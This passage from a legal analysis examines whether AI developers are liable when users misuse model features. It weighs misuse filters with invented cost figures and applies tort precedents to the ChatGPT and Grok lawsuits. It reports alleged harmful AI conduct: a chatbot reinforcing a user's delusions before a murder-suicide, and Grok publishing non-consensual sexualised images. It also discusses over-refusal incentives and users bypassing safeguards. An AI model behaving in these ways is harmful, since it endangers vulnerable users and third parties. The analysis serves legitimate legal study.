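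A filter would cut the success rate to 1%, and the developer could then expect one injury a year, costing $5 million. The filter would cost $45 million a year, including the value of the legitimate use it blocks by mistake. It would therefore avoid $95 million of harm a year for $45 million, and a developer that left it out would look careless.

Suppose instead that one success in a million leads to an injury. The expected harm without the filter is then $10 million, and the filter prevents $9.5 million of it. The filter costs nearly five times that amount, so leaving it out looks sensible, even though the developer's tests, misuse success rate and filter are the same as before.

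The break-even point follows from the number of successes the filter prevents, which is 1.9 million. If *h* is the chance that a success leads to an injury, the filter pays for itself when

1,900,000 × *h* × $5 million > $45 million

which is true when *h* is above about 1 in 211,000. An error in the measured success rate would matter much less. If the true rate were 15%, the break-even point would be about 1 in 156,000, and at 25% it would be about 1 in 267,000. Estimates of *h* can differ by far more than that. The quantity that the developer has measured least therefore decides the case.

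Uncertainty about *h* does not excuse the developer from acting. If it gives equal weight to an expert who says 1 in 100,000 and another who says 1 in a million, it should expect the filter to avoid about $52 million (the average of $95 million and $9.5 million), which is still more than $45 million. The high estimate accounts for most of the average, as it usually will when estimates differ by large factors.

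A jury might treat the same disagreement differently. If it tried to decide which expert was right and found them equally convincing, a negligence plaintiff would lose because she had not proved her figure. She could answer that the jury should judge the decision as the developer faced it, with even odds that the feature would do $100 million of harm a year. A careful company would have paid for the filter on those odds. Under the *Barker* test she might not need this argument, because the burden of proof would fall on the developer, whose estimate of *h* would be no more convincing than hers.

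The example also shows why the marginal version of the formula matters. Suppose a second filter costs another $10 million and cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.1%. At the higher injury rate, the second filter avoids only $4.5 million in harm, less than half its cost, even though the two filters together cost $55 million and avoid $99.5 million. A plaintiff hurt despite the first filter would have a weak claim that the developer should have installed the second.

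### Comparing the alternatives

A plaintiff can propose more than one way to make a feature safer, and the developer may have chosen one that was better than nothing but worse than another. The table extends the example, again with invented figures. The lower limit reduces the success rate to 5%. Staged access, which here means restricting the feature to people whose identity the developer has checked, reduces attempts to one million a year but leaves the success rate at 20%. The cost of not releasing the feature is the value everyone loses by doing without it.

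| Choice | Yearly cost of the choice | Cost plus remaining harm, if 1 success in 100,000 injures | Cost plus remaining harm, if 1 in 1,000,000 injures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without protection | $0 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Lower limit | $60 million | $85 million | $62.5 million |
| Filter | $45 million | $50 million | $45.5 million |
| Staged access | $70 million | $80 million | $71 million |
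| No release | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |

At the higher injury rate, choosing the lower limit is better than doing nothing, but a plaintiff could still argue that a filter would have prevented more harm for less money. Withholding the feature is the best choice only if more than about one success in 2,000 leads to an injury.

A lower limit on input length is the simplest safeguard to build and the easiest to explain to a jury, but it restricts every user who needs longer inputs, including those with harmless purposes. Anthropic rejected a lower limit for that reason when it described its 2024 findings.

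A filter is more selective, and its cost has fallen quickly. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that a filter aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons cut the success rate of misuse in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the share of ordinary conversations that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, the company described a successor that added about 1% to computing costs and refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A court judges an alternative design by what was practical when the developer distributed the product, so a developer could plausibly have argued at the start of 2025 that such a filter was too expensive, but that argument would have been much harder to make a year later.

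Those figures cover subjects that few ordinary users have reason to ask about. Filters wrongly block more requests where harmless and harmful ones look alike, as in computer security, where the same knowledge can be used to repair a weakness or exploit it. The broader safeguards of Claude Fable 5 triggered in a few percent of sessions, but that share includes real attempts at misuse and counts sessions rather than requests, so it is not comparable with 0.05%. Still, it suggests that a court can infer little from a low error rate on weapons questions about how often a filter for hacking or fraud would block legitimate requests.

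How much a filter burdens legitimate users also depends on what happens after it triggers. According to a company statement that Ramakrishnan quotes, Fable 5 passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. A researcher whom the filter stopped by mistake still got an answer, so she lost only the difference in quality between the two models. Plaintiffs could cite this design against a developer that rejected a filter after assuming that every false alarm would leave the user without an answer.

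Staged access can give defenders a head start. Ramakrishnan describes how operators of important computer systems might receive a powerful model before the public does, so they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the model too. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released the smallest version of a language model and held back the larger ones because of possible misuse. In February 2026, OpenAI began letting users verify their identity to get access for high-risk security work. Checks like these take up legitimate users' time, reduce their privacy, and shut out people who would have used the model well but cannot prove it, such as a student or a volunteer who maintains free software.

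It is doubtful whether staged access counts as an alternative *design*, because the model is the same whoever receives it and only the developer's procedure for granting access changes. Negligence fits better, as it does for the monitoring failures that Ramakrishnan discusses, because the jury can assess the procedure as well as the software. Withholding a feature altogether raises the same difficulty, since the Restatement's ordinary test compares one design with another. A plaintiff who believes that no version should have reached the public will usually do better to argue that the decision to release was negligent.

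Ramakrishnan also warns against rules that favour one kind of safeguard for reasons unrelated to safety. In his example, a developer can either train a model to refuse suspicious requests or check users' identities before giving them a version that answers freely. If the developer were liable whenever the model itself behaved carelessly, it would have an incentive to choose refusal training even where identity checks would prevent at least as much harm. Negligence law has the advantage of leaving the choice of method open.

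### Whose benefits count

The hypothetical filter's $45 million cost includes the value of the legitimate use it would block. Some of that use benefits people who never touch the model. A security engineer who uses the model to find a flaw protects everyone who runs the repaired program, and a doctor who uses it to reach the right diagnosis helps a patient who may not know that AI was involved. Economists call these external benefits, and the developer cannot charge for them.

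Ramakrishnan argues that a developer that paid for every injury but earned nothing from most of the good its model did would make the model too cautious. He considers this a strong reason to prefer negligence to a general rule of strict liability. He imagines a company deciding how freely a chatbot should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the company had to pay whenever somebody used the answer for self-harm, it might rationally have the model refuse far more often than is good for the public. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only when the decision to answer was unjustified, so its interest would be closer to the public's.

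Supporters of strict liability reply that the government could subsidise AI development in proportion to its external benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy, however large, would not change the company's decision about the medicine question, because the company would still save money on each refusal. Only a payment tied to that kind of answer would help, and no legislature is likely to set prices for thousands of kinds of answer. His argument is persuasive for information that is mostly useful, but less so when a cheap filter could separate the useful requests from the dangerous ones, because a developer could then reduce its liability without refusing many people.

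The usual tests for design defects weigh benefits, as negligence does, but Ramakrishnan worries that product law is less suited to this problem because it grew out of consumer protection and still tends to judge a product from the consumer's perspective. The list of considerations in *Barker* includes the drawbacks of a safer design for "the consumer" and mentions nobody else, although the standard jury instruction allows for other relevant factors. A defendant relying on the benefit to the patient or the public would need the judge to allow it as one of those factors.

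Judging a feature from the consumer's viewpoint can also hide harm to other people. Ramakrishnan mentions a developer that could make an open-weight model less useful for starting a pandemic, but only by also making it less useful for legitimate biological research. Researchers would bear nearly all of the burden, while nearly all of the safety benefit would go to everyone else. He expects companies to tend to favour their paying users anyway, as carmakers have often favoured passengers over pedestrians.

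In the invented example, suppose that 19 of the 20 people injured each year don't use the product. A jury that considered only users would count $5 million of expected harm and find a $45 million filter far too expensive. The law doesn't allow a jury to ignore bystanders, since California extended strict product liability to them in 1969. But an argument about what customers want from the feature could lead a jury to discount bystanders' injuries somewhat. Under negligence, the developer owes care to everyone it foreseeably endangers, so the calculation includes bystanders from the start.

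Competition affects both the cost and the benefit of a filter. If the filter drives legitimate customers to a rival, the developer loses revenue, but the customers still get most of the benefit, so a court should count only what they lose by switching. Attackers may switch too, and if half of the blocked misuse moved to other companies' models, the filter would avoid $47.5 million of harm rather than $95 million, barely more than its cost. Developers will probably make this argument more often as capable open-weight models spread. A court might be reluctant to accept it, because every company in the industry could use the same excuse, which would defeat Hand's point about the tugboats that a whole industry can be negligent.

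### The drug that Gilead held back

Some developers will have a safer version of a model in the laboratory while the public uses a more dangerous one. In the nearest recent precedent, decided on 3 August 2026, the California Supreme Court ruled 6–1 for Gilead Sciences, a drug company that had delayed a possibly safer HIV treatment.

Gilead's first drug of this type, TDF, won federal approval in October 2001. The next month the company applied to begin human tests of a related compound, TAF. It gave TAF to 20 people and TDF to 10 others for 14 days, and in 2004 it stopped developing TAF. It resumed development in 2010 and won approval for TAF in November 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired. Patients who had taken TDF said it had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer and shelved it to maximize profits from both patents. Gilead replied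 that the early results had not shown a meaningful improvement.

The patients argued that Gilead had been negligent in taking so long to bring the alternative to market. They did not claim that TDF was defective or that Gilead should have withdrawn it. A lower appeals court allowed the claim in 2024. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a drug manufacturer owes users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when it decides whether and when to bring a supposedly safer drug to market.

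Groban seriously doubted that a manufacturer could ever be negligent over a product without a defect, but did not decide the point. He assumed that such a duty might exist and relied on *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), under which California courts can exempt a whole category of conduct from the general duty of care. He reasoned that a company could not know from a two-week trial that TAF was safer, and that the injuries depended on later trials, the federal regulator's decision and individual doctors' choices. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter human trials win approval. Gilead had estimated that finishing the work would cost about $100 million. Groban also feared that companies would stop studying backup drugs if promising early results could be used against them.

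Guerrero agreed with the result but would have gone further. In her view, anyone who sues a manufacturer for negligence over an injury from its product must always prove a defect, and these plaintiffs had conceded there was none.

Justice Kelli Evans dissented, accusing the majority of granting drug companies sweeping immunity, however unreasonable their conduct. She argued that a jury should decide whether Gilead knew that TAF was safer, since juries already decide equally technical questions in asbestos and medical treatment cases. She also argued that Gilead faced little of the ordinary pressure to improve a product, because its patents left patients without an alternative and its revenue from the two drugs had exceeded $100 billion. Her objection is strongest on the question of knowledge, because the majority had heard no evidence about what Gilead knew when it concluded that no company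 could know enough at that stage.

### Would the ruling protect an AI developer?

Suppose a developer releases a model without the filter from the invented example, although it has a tested version with the filter ready. A person injured by a user of the model sues, alleging that the released version is defective. *Gilead* should not bar her claim, because the patients in that case had conceded that the drug they took was not defective. Groban wrote that ordinary claims about defective products remain available, and he gave the example of a plaintiff who shows that a drug was negligently designed because a better alternative was worth its burden. The filtered version would be her reasonable alternative design, and the developer's own tests would help her prove that it worked.

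Even a plaintiff who conceded that the released model was not defective could distinguish *Gilead*. Gibson Dunn observes in *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* that the court relied heavily on the fact that TAF, the alternative drug, had neither completed large-scale human testing nor won approval. An American developer does not normally need a regulator's permission to switch on a filter. It can test the filter on thousands of requests before release, and on a hosted model it can apply the filter to every user at once, with no doctor choosing between two versions. Far fewer uncertain events therefore separate the developer's decision from an injury than separated Gilead's decision from its patients' injuries.

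The ruling would help a developer more if the safer version were a new model still in training. Early tests of a model can mislead, as early drug trials can, and a new model may improve in one respect but get worse in another, as Claude Fable 5.1 did compared with Fable 5. A plaintiff who complained only that a company had not finished its next model sooner would be making almost the same claim as the patients.

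Groban said the court was not deciding whether the exemption extends beyond medicine. But he warned that the patients' theory could expose a carmaker to liability for not offering automatic emergency braking earlier, which suggests he would be wary of the theory in other industries. Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don’t have ‘duty to innovate’, California court rules* reports that Uber and Lyft supported Gilead, so businesses outside medicine evidently expected the case to affect them. Evans thought drugs were a special case because of the patents, and that car buyers can choose another make or pay for extra safety. An AI company's customers have similar choices, but those choices don't protect a stranger whom a customer attacks.

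A developer that wants to rely on *Gilead* may have to give up the defence that its chatbot is not a product, which OpenAI has argued about ChatGPT. Guerrero's rule that there is no negligence without a defect applies to manufacturers and their products. If a California court accepted that the chatbot is not a product, the developer could hardly insist that a negligence plaintiff prove a product defect. It could still ask for an exemption under *Rowland*, but it would have to show that the court's reasons for protecting the maker of an untested drug also apply to a filter the developer had already tested.

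## Does a user's deliberate misuse relieve the developer?

Even when a plaintiff proves that a safer design was worth its cost, the developer can reply that somebody else chose to do the harm. It can argue that it had no duty to protect people from another person's wrong, that the design was not defective because the feature was safe for anyone who used it properly, or that the misuse was a superseding cause, a later act that a court treats as ending the first party's responsibility. The duty argument is the most useful to a developer because judges decide duty as a question of law, often for a whole category of conduct, so a win can end the case before trial and discourage similar suits. Juries normally decide the other two issues on the facts of the particular case.

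Under the Restatement, people other than the wrongdoer can also be liable for a wrong. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) on physical and emotional harm provides that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's improper conduct. For example, a hotel clerk who hands a stranger the key to a guest's room is careless only because of what the stranger might do. On causation, section 449 of the older Restatement (Second) provides that a third person's act, even a crime, does not end the defendant's responsibility if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant careless. Otherwise the hotel would escape liability whenever the stranger did the very harm that made it careless to hand over the key. By the same reasoning, a developer that was careless to leave out a misuse filter cannot escape liability merely because a user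 then misused the feature.

These rules help a plaintiff only if reasonable care required the precaution, and judges can rule out a duty on policy grounds, as Groban did for Gilead. On defects, the product liability Restatement's commentary says that makers should plan for foreseeable misuse but not for every conceivable abuse. Most of the disagreement in the cases is about which misuses makers should plan for.

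### Snapchat, Boeing and Apple

In *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.* (2022), the Georgia Supreme Court held that deliberate misuse does not always defeat a design claim. The case involved the same Snapchat speed filter as *Lemmon*. Christal McGee was using the filter while driving at 107 miles an hour when she hit Wentworth Maynard's car and severely injured him. A lower appeals court had ruled that a maker's design duty does not extend to a third party's intentional and wrongful misuse. Justice Colvin found no basis for that exception in Georgia's precedents. She held that a maker must take reasonable care to reduce the foreseeable risks of its design, including risks that depend on somebody else's wrongdoing. Deliberate misuse can still help the maker if it was too unlikely to foresee, if it was unlikely enough that ignoring it was reasonable, or if a jury decides that the misuser was the sole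 cause of the injury.

The Maynards alleged that Snap knew drivers were making a game of reaching 100 miles an hour and knew of at least one earlier crash. Snap pointed to its terms of use, which forbade illegal use, and to a pop-up warning against using the app while driving. The trial judge thought that McGee's disregard of both broke the chain of causation. Colvin instead listed the warning among the allegations suggesting that Snap could foresee the danger. A plaintiff could use an AI developer's usage policy in the same way, since companies usually forbid only what they expect some users to do. Colvin also noted that the app kept installing updates, so the Maynards might show that Snap had released new versions after learning how people were using the filter.

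The court sent the case back without deciding whether Snap had been careless. Goldman, in *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, called the opinion troubling because it exposes every internet service to possible liability "when criminals inevitably misuse their tools". But inevitable misuse is also foreseeable, so his concern is better understood as a policy argument for limiting the duty. He also says the court neglected the free speech issues.

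The plaintiffs in *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003) alleged that Boeing had designed cockpit doors too weak to keep out the hijackers of the planes that crashed at the Pentagon and in Pennsylvania. Boeing argued that it could not have foreseen the attacks. Judge Alvin Hellerstein acknowledged that nobody had combined a hijacking with a suicide attack of this kind before, but he refused to dismiss the claims. He reasoned that hijackings and suicide attacks had each happened often, and that a crash after intruders took over the cockpit was the kind of danger a secure door should prevent. No jury ever decided the claims. Hellerstein described the risk broadly, and under the same approach, a criminal's use of an AI model in a new kind of scheme may still fall within the risk that the developer's safeguards were meant to reduce.

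The case closest to the release of an AI feature concerns the AirTag, a coin-sized tracking device that Apple launched in April 2021 for finding keys and bags. Thirty-eight people sued, alleging that stalkers had used AirTags to follow them. Apple had built in protections, including an alert on the victim's phone and a sound from the tag, but the plaintiffs considered them inadequate. They alleged that the phone alert originally took 72 hours to appear and, by Apple's later estimate, still took four to eight hours. The sound was about as loud as a normal conversation, and stalkers could avoid it by buying AirTags with disabled speakers online.

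In *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc*, Chhabria (2024) allowed three of the AirTag plaintiffs to pursue negligence and strict liability claims under California law, while calling it "a close question". Apple relied on *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), in which a California appeals court held that it had no duty to design a phone that drivers could not use for video calls. Judge Chhabria found a closer connection between product and harm in the AirTag case, because a tracker's only function is to report a location and a stalker uses that function. The device also matters less to everyday life than a phone, so a duty of care would burden society less. The *Modisette* court had worried that a duty would spread to everything that might distract a driver, including maps and cups of coffee, but no similar range of products helps stalkers.

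Apple also argued that the court should ask whether stalking was foreseeable *despite* its safety measures. Chhabria replied that a company cannot avoid a duty of care by asserting that it took care, and that whether Apple had done enough was a separate question for later. He applied California's rule that a third party's conduct is a superseding cause only if both the conduct and the injury were unforeseeable. But he rejected the claims of a father whose wife had hidden AirTags in their son's belongings, because the complaint did not connect the father's distress to any particular flaw in the safeguards.

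Apple foresaw a particular kind of misuse, released the product with partial protection and improved the protection later. Many AI developers do the same. But a general-purpose model has many uses, like the phone in *Modisette*, so the result may depend on how a court defines the category. The developer would call its product a general assistant, while the plaintiff would call it a feature that edits photographs of real people. Chhabria noted that neither side in *Hughes* had defined the right category, and he placed the burden of defining it on the party seeking an exemption from the ordinary duty of care.

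### Guns and fertiliser

In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), one shooting survivor and relatives of people killed with handguns argued that gun makers' careless marketing and distribution had made it easy for criminals to get guns. A federal jury found several makers liable to the survivor. On appeal, the federal court asked New York's highest court whether the makers owed a duty of care to people shot with illegally obtained guns, and the New York court answered no.

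The New York court held that foreseeability alone does not create a duty. Wholesalers, shops, later buyers and often a thief stood between a maker and a shooting, and the class of possible plaintiffs included every victim of gun violence. The plaintiffs had statistics about guns used in crime, but they had not shown that identifiable dealers supplied a disproportionate share of them. Without such evidence, the court thought, the proposed duty would be far wider than the danger it was meant to avert. It left open the possibility that better evidence could support a duty in another case. Nobody claimed that the guns were defective, which limits the value of *Hamilton* as a precedent against design claims. (In 2005 Congress gave gun makers a broad statutory immunity, which AI developers do not have.)

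The plaintiffs in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI* sued over the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, alleging that ICI had carelessly sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate as fertiliser and that the bombers bought it from a farm co-operative. The federal appeals court held that the bombing was a superseding cause as a matter of law. It reasoned that such a bomb was so difficult to make that the people able to do it were not a "recognizable percentage" of the population.

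*Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) arose from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The owner of the complex sued fertiliser makers, arguing that they could have used additives to make their products harder to detonate. A federal appeals court affirmed the dismissal. The fertiliser was not dangerous until the bombers altered it and combined it with other ingredients, and the court did not think the makers should have foreseen this.

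### What separates the cases

| Case | Misuse the maker allegedly knew or should have known about | Proposed safeguard | Maker's control after sale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maynard* | Drivers using this filter at very high speed | Remove or restrict the filter | Software updates | Claim proceeded |
| *September 11* (Boeing) | Earlier hijackings | A stronger cockpit door | Limited | Claims proceeded |
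| *Hughes* | Stalking with this device | Faster and clearer alerts | Software updates | Three plaintiffs proceeded |
| *Hamilton* | Crime with handguns in general | Stricter supervision of dealers | Limited | No duty |
| *Gaines-Tabb* | Rare fertiliser bombs | A less explosive product | None | Superseding cause |
| *Arcadian* | Rare fertiliser bombs | Additives | None | Claim dismissed |

The makers in the first three cases did not know who would misuse their products. Snap and Apple allegedly knew that people were misusing a particular feature in a particular way. The gun makers knew only that criminals use guns, and the evidence did not tie that fact to a sales practice they could change at reasonable cost. An AI developer's test result that links misuse to input length is much more like the knowledge alleged in *Maynard* than the statistics in *Hamilton*.

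Most design claims require an available safeguard, but that is evidently not enough, since the plaintiffs in *Arcadian* proposed one and still lost. Control after sale seems to matter less to whether a claim can begin. Boeing could not by itself strengthen the door of an airliner already in service, yet it had to defend the design it had sold. Control does make a plaintiff's case easier to explain, because a company that can change every copy overnight cannot say that the product left its control years ago. The developer of a hosted model has more control than any maker in the table. The publisher of an open-weight model has about as much as a fertiliser company, though it gave up control by choice.

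The number of steps between the product and the victim probably matters most. McGee needed only to open the filter and accelerate, and a stalker needs only to hide the tag, but the bomber in *Gaines-Tabb* had to obtain other materials and carry out difficult work. The number of steps also favours developers in cases about biological or chemical weapons, where a model's answer is only one of the things an attacker needs. But the *Gaines-Tabb* court relied on the rarity of the necessary skill, and a capable model can supply skill. If a model lets untrained people do much more of the work, as the UK AI Security Institute found for written virus-recovery protocols, more people become capable of the crime and the court's reasoning becomes less persuasive.

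### A user who harms himself

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because it was a deliberate act. They made exceptions for defendants such as hospitals and prisons, which have a duty to protect people in their care, and for defendants whose wrong caused the person's mental breakdown. Families suing chatbot companies have to persuade a court either to extend one of those exceptions or to accept that ordinary foreseeability is enough. Section 449's reasoning helps them if they allege that the company carelessly failed to protect users in crisis, because self-harm is then the hazard that made the conduct careless.

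OpenAI raised the misuse defence in November 2025, in its answer to a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. It attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT, cited a ban in its terms on bypassing safeguards, and said the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. A court could treat those referrals as evidence that OpenAI took care. The family could answer that a system which detected a danger so often should have done more than repeat the same advice.

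Most states reduce damages by the injured person's share of the fault. If the loss is $5 million and the jury assigns 40% of the fault to the user, his family recovers $3 million in a state such as California. Many states also refuse any damages once the user's share passes a threshold. In 2023, Florida adopted a rule for most injury suits that bars recovery by a plaintiff with more than half the fault. Juries usually judge a child against other children of similar age and experience, which makes a large share of fault less likely in cases like Raine's.

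The two suits over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, show why a user's claim can fare differently from a third party's even when both rest on the same conversations. The complaints allege that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions, including his belief that his mother was spying on him, before he killed her and himself in August 2025. Judge Richard Seeborg reasoned in an April 2026 ruling that the two cases raise different causation questions, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. One is whether the chatbot encouraged delusions and violence against others in a way that caused Adams's death. The other is whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. A jury could find causation in one case but not the other. The ruling concerned only timing,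 so Seeborg did not decide duty or superseding cause.

### A stranger harmed by a user

A stranger such as Adams normally has no fault that would reduce her damages, and she never agreed to the developer's terms. But a developer can blame a criminal, whose responsibility is usually obvious. Whether that is a defence depends heavily on what the developer knew and could have done.

The Florida State University suits test this question most directly. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss her suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped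 plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor filed a separate federal suit in August 2026. No decision on OpenAI's motion had been reported by early December.

OpenAI's argument would be harder to make if its staff had identified the attacker in advance, as plaintiffs allege they did before the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province claims that OpenAI staff flagged the shooter's ChatGPT messages as dangerous and that the company's leaders rejected a recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits by victims and their families (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the allegations are true, OpenAI had much more specific knowledge than Snap or Apple did, although a duty to contact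 the police raises separate problems about warning and privacy.

The suits over Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, involve fewer steps between misuse and injury. Grok could edit a photograph on the social network X at a user's request and post the result publicly. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, paying users first had access to Grok on X in December 2024, and image generation opened to all users a year later. Plaintiffs say the chatbot then produced huge numbers of sexualised images of women and minors without their consent. The company restricted the feature on 8 January 2026.

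ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* reports that a proposed class action in California alleges Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, of which about 41% to 65% were sexualised. That would be between 1.8 million and 2.9 million sexualised images, or at least 200,000 a day. The figure overstates misuse to the extent that people asked for sexualised images of themselves, which is apparently how the trend began. It also covers only the peak, so the plaintiffs would need comparable earlier figures to prove that misuse grew when the company gave more people access.

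The complaint makes eleven claims, including product liability and negligence. According to *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026), it accuses xAI of abandoning standard industry safeguards and failing to test properly for misuse before release. The complaint also alleges that xAI's instructions to Grok placed no restrictions on adult sexual content in many situations. The plaintiffs allege that after the public outcry, xAI exploited the demand by limiting the image feature on X to paying customers. Restricting a dangerous feature to subscribers might reduce misuse, because subscribers are easier to identify, but it also gives a jury reason to suspect that revenue influenced the decision.

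These plaintiffs have an advantage over someone injured with a bomb or a stolen password. When Grok posted an unwanted sexual image of a real person, the successful misuse was itself the injury, so *h*, the chance in the earlier expected-loss formula that a success leads to an injury, is close to one. The user still made the request, but the harm required no further skilled or independent act. The developer's own system produced and published the image, whereas Apple's product in *Hughes* helped a stalker find his victim.

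xAI has emphasised the user's part in this. It has since become part of SpaceX and taken the name SpaceXSI, and it faces a suit in London from Jess Asato, a British member of parliament. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports its argument that it did not breach data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato replies that the company admits building the model, adding graphic details to users' requests and publishing the results from an account it controls. Her claims concern English privacy and data protection law, so the outcome will not bind an American court. But if an American plaintiff proved the same facts, they would weaken the argument that the user was the sole cause.

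In September 2026, the judge in the California class action refused to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He has not decided whether xAI owed the plaintiffs a duty or whether its users' conduct was a superseding cause. Venue is also disputed in a separate design-defect suit that Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed in New York. Baldocchi explains in *Defective by Design?* that xAI responded by suing her in Texas for breaching its user agreement. Another proposed class action accuses xAI of knowingly allowing abusive images and using them to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that were proved, foreseeability would hardly matter, because the company would have known what was happening.

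xAI has also tried to make a misuser pay. In July 2026 it sued a man whom it accused of using Grok to create child sexual abuse material, and it asked the court to order him to cover the cost of suits by his victims. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes the company's claim that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for missing and exploited children. Those figures support xAI's claim that it enforces its rules. They would also help a plaintiff show that it knew how often users broke them. Even if xAI wins, one man is unlikely to be able to pay for many victims' injuries, so such suits do little to reduce a developer's exposure.

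A developer that is held liable may still be able to shift part of the damages to the criminal. In *Couch v. Red Roof Inns* (2012), about an attack on a motel guest, Georgia's highest court held that a jury could divide the damages between a careless property owner and the attacker. If a jury assigned 90% of a $5 million loss to the criminal, a developer under the same rule would owe $500,000, and the victim would probably never collect the rest. Florida's highest court disagreed in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), about a shooting in a shop's car park, because it thought a defendant should not reduce its liability by blaming the criminal it had a duty to guard against. The Florida legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023, but not for companies in general.

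### A user who defeated the safeguards himself

A user who deliberately bypasses a safeguard and is hurt by the result has the weakest claim of the three plaintiffs. The developer can argue that the user caused their own injury, accepted the risk, or altered the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court gave makers strong protection against claims about altered products. A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to make production easier, and the machine injured a 17-year-old worker's hand. The maker knew about the practice, but the court held that the maker was not liable for a substantial alteration made after the machine left its control.

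That rule fits hosted models poorly, because the model never leaves the developer's control and a user who tricks it with carefully chosen words has not altered it. It fits open-weight models better, because users can alter the model, including its safeguards. Even then, a plaintiff could cite *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), in which the same New York court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard because a jury could find that the maker had deliberately designed the forklift for use without the guard. Developers publish a model's parameters largely so that other people can modify it, and a plaintiff could argue that removable safeguards are part of that design.

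Defeating a safeguard also has to mean more than continuing to use the product. If protection weakens over a long conversation, as OpenAI acknowledged it sometimes does, a distressed person can get a dangerous answer without trying to bypass the safeguard. That person is in a very different position from a skilled tester who spends seven hours breaking a filter. Between these extremes, the effort a bypass takes should affect how much fault a jury assigns to the user and how foreseeable it considers the user's conduct. If ordinary users can defeat a safeguard in minutes, the developer has little basis for calling the misuse unforeseeable.

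A user's fault does not count against the people he harms. If he bypasses a safeguard and attacks a stranger, her claim against the developer depends on whether it should have expected that kind of bypass and could have built a stronger safeguard. The silenced AirTags raise the same problem, since the victim had no part in disabling the speaker.

### What a misuse trend adds

A misuse trend can make a developer almost certain that some people will misuse a feature, but it doesn't identify them or give the developer reason to suspect any particular user. In the earlier invented example, the feature without a filter causes an average of 20 injuries a year. If the injuries occur independently, the chance of a year without any is *e*<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in 485 million. But if the feature has 100 million users and each injury involves a different one, the chance that a particular user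 will injure someone that year is only one in five million.

For a design claim, the total amount of misuse matters, because a filter or a lower input limit works against misusers whom the developer cannot identify. Boeing, for example, did not need to know who would hijack a plane to build a stronger cockpit door. Stopping a particular attacker by closing his account or contacting the police requires information about him, which a curve drawn from test results does not provide. OpenAI's reply that it could not have known the gunman's plan is therefore a better answer to the claim that it should have warned someone than to a claim that it should have designed ChatGPT differently.

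A developer can still argue from *Hamilton* that statistical certainty about misuse does not create a duty, since anyone who sells enough kitchen knives can be certain that somebody will use one in a crime. The better reply is that a misuse trend, unlike a general prediction of crime, connects a change in misuse to a choice the developer controls. That helps to supply what the New York court found missing from the plaintiffs' statistics. If misuse succeeds 2% of the time at one input limit and 20% at a longer one, the plaintiff can confine the proposed duty to the longer limit.

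The trend is less useful for showing that a "recognizable percentage" of people will do harm, as the *Gaines-Tabb* court required. A test measures how often attempts succeed, not how many people make them, so a plaintiff would also need field data such as xAI's suspension figures. Georgia's standard is easier to meet. Its courts require an injury to be a "probable" result of the defendant's carelessness, but Colvin explained that "probable" means only an appreciable risk that would make a prudent person hold back. In either state, the evidence has to concern the same kind of harm that occurred. A rising curve for requests about weapons would be weak evidence that a developer should have foreseen stalking.

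The same measurements can help a plaintiff show that a missing safeguard would have made a difference, which the father in *Hughes* failed to show. If a filter would have cut the success rate from 20% to 1%, it would have stopped about 95% of the attempts that succeeded. A plaintiff harmed by one of those attempts could argue that the filter would probably have protected her, if her attacker was typical and would not have turned to another model. A safeguard that cut the rate only from 20% to 15% would have stopped a quarter of the successful attempts, too few to meet the usual standard of more likely than not.

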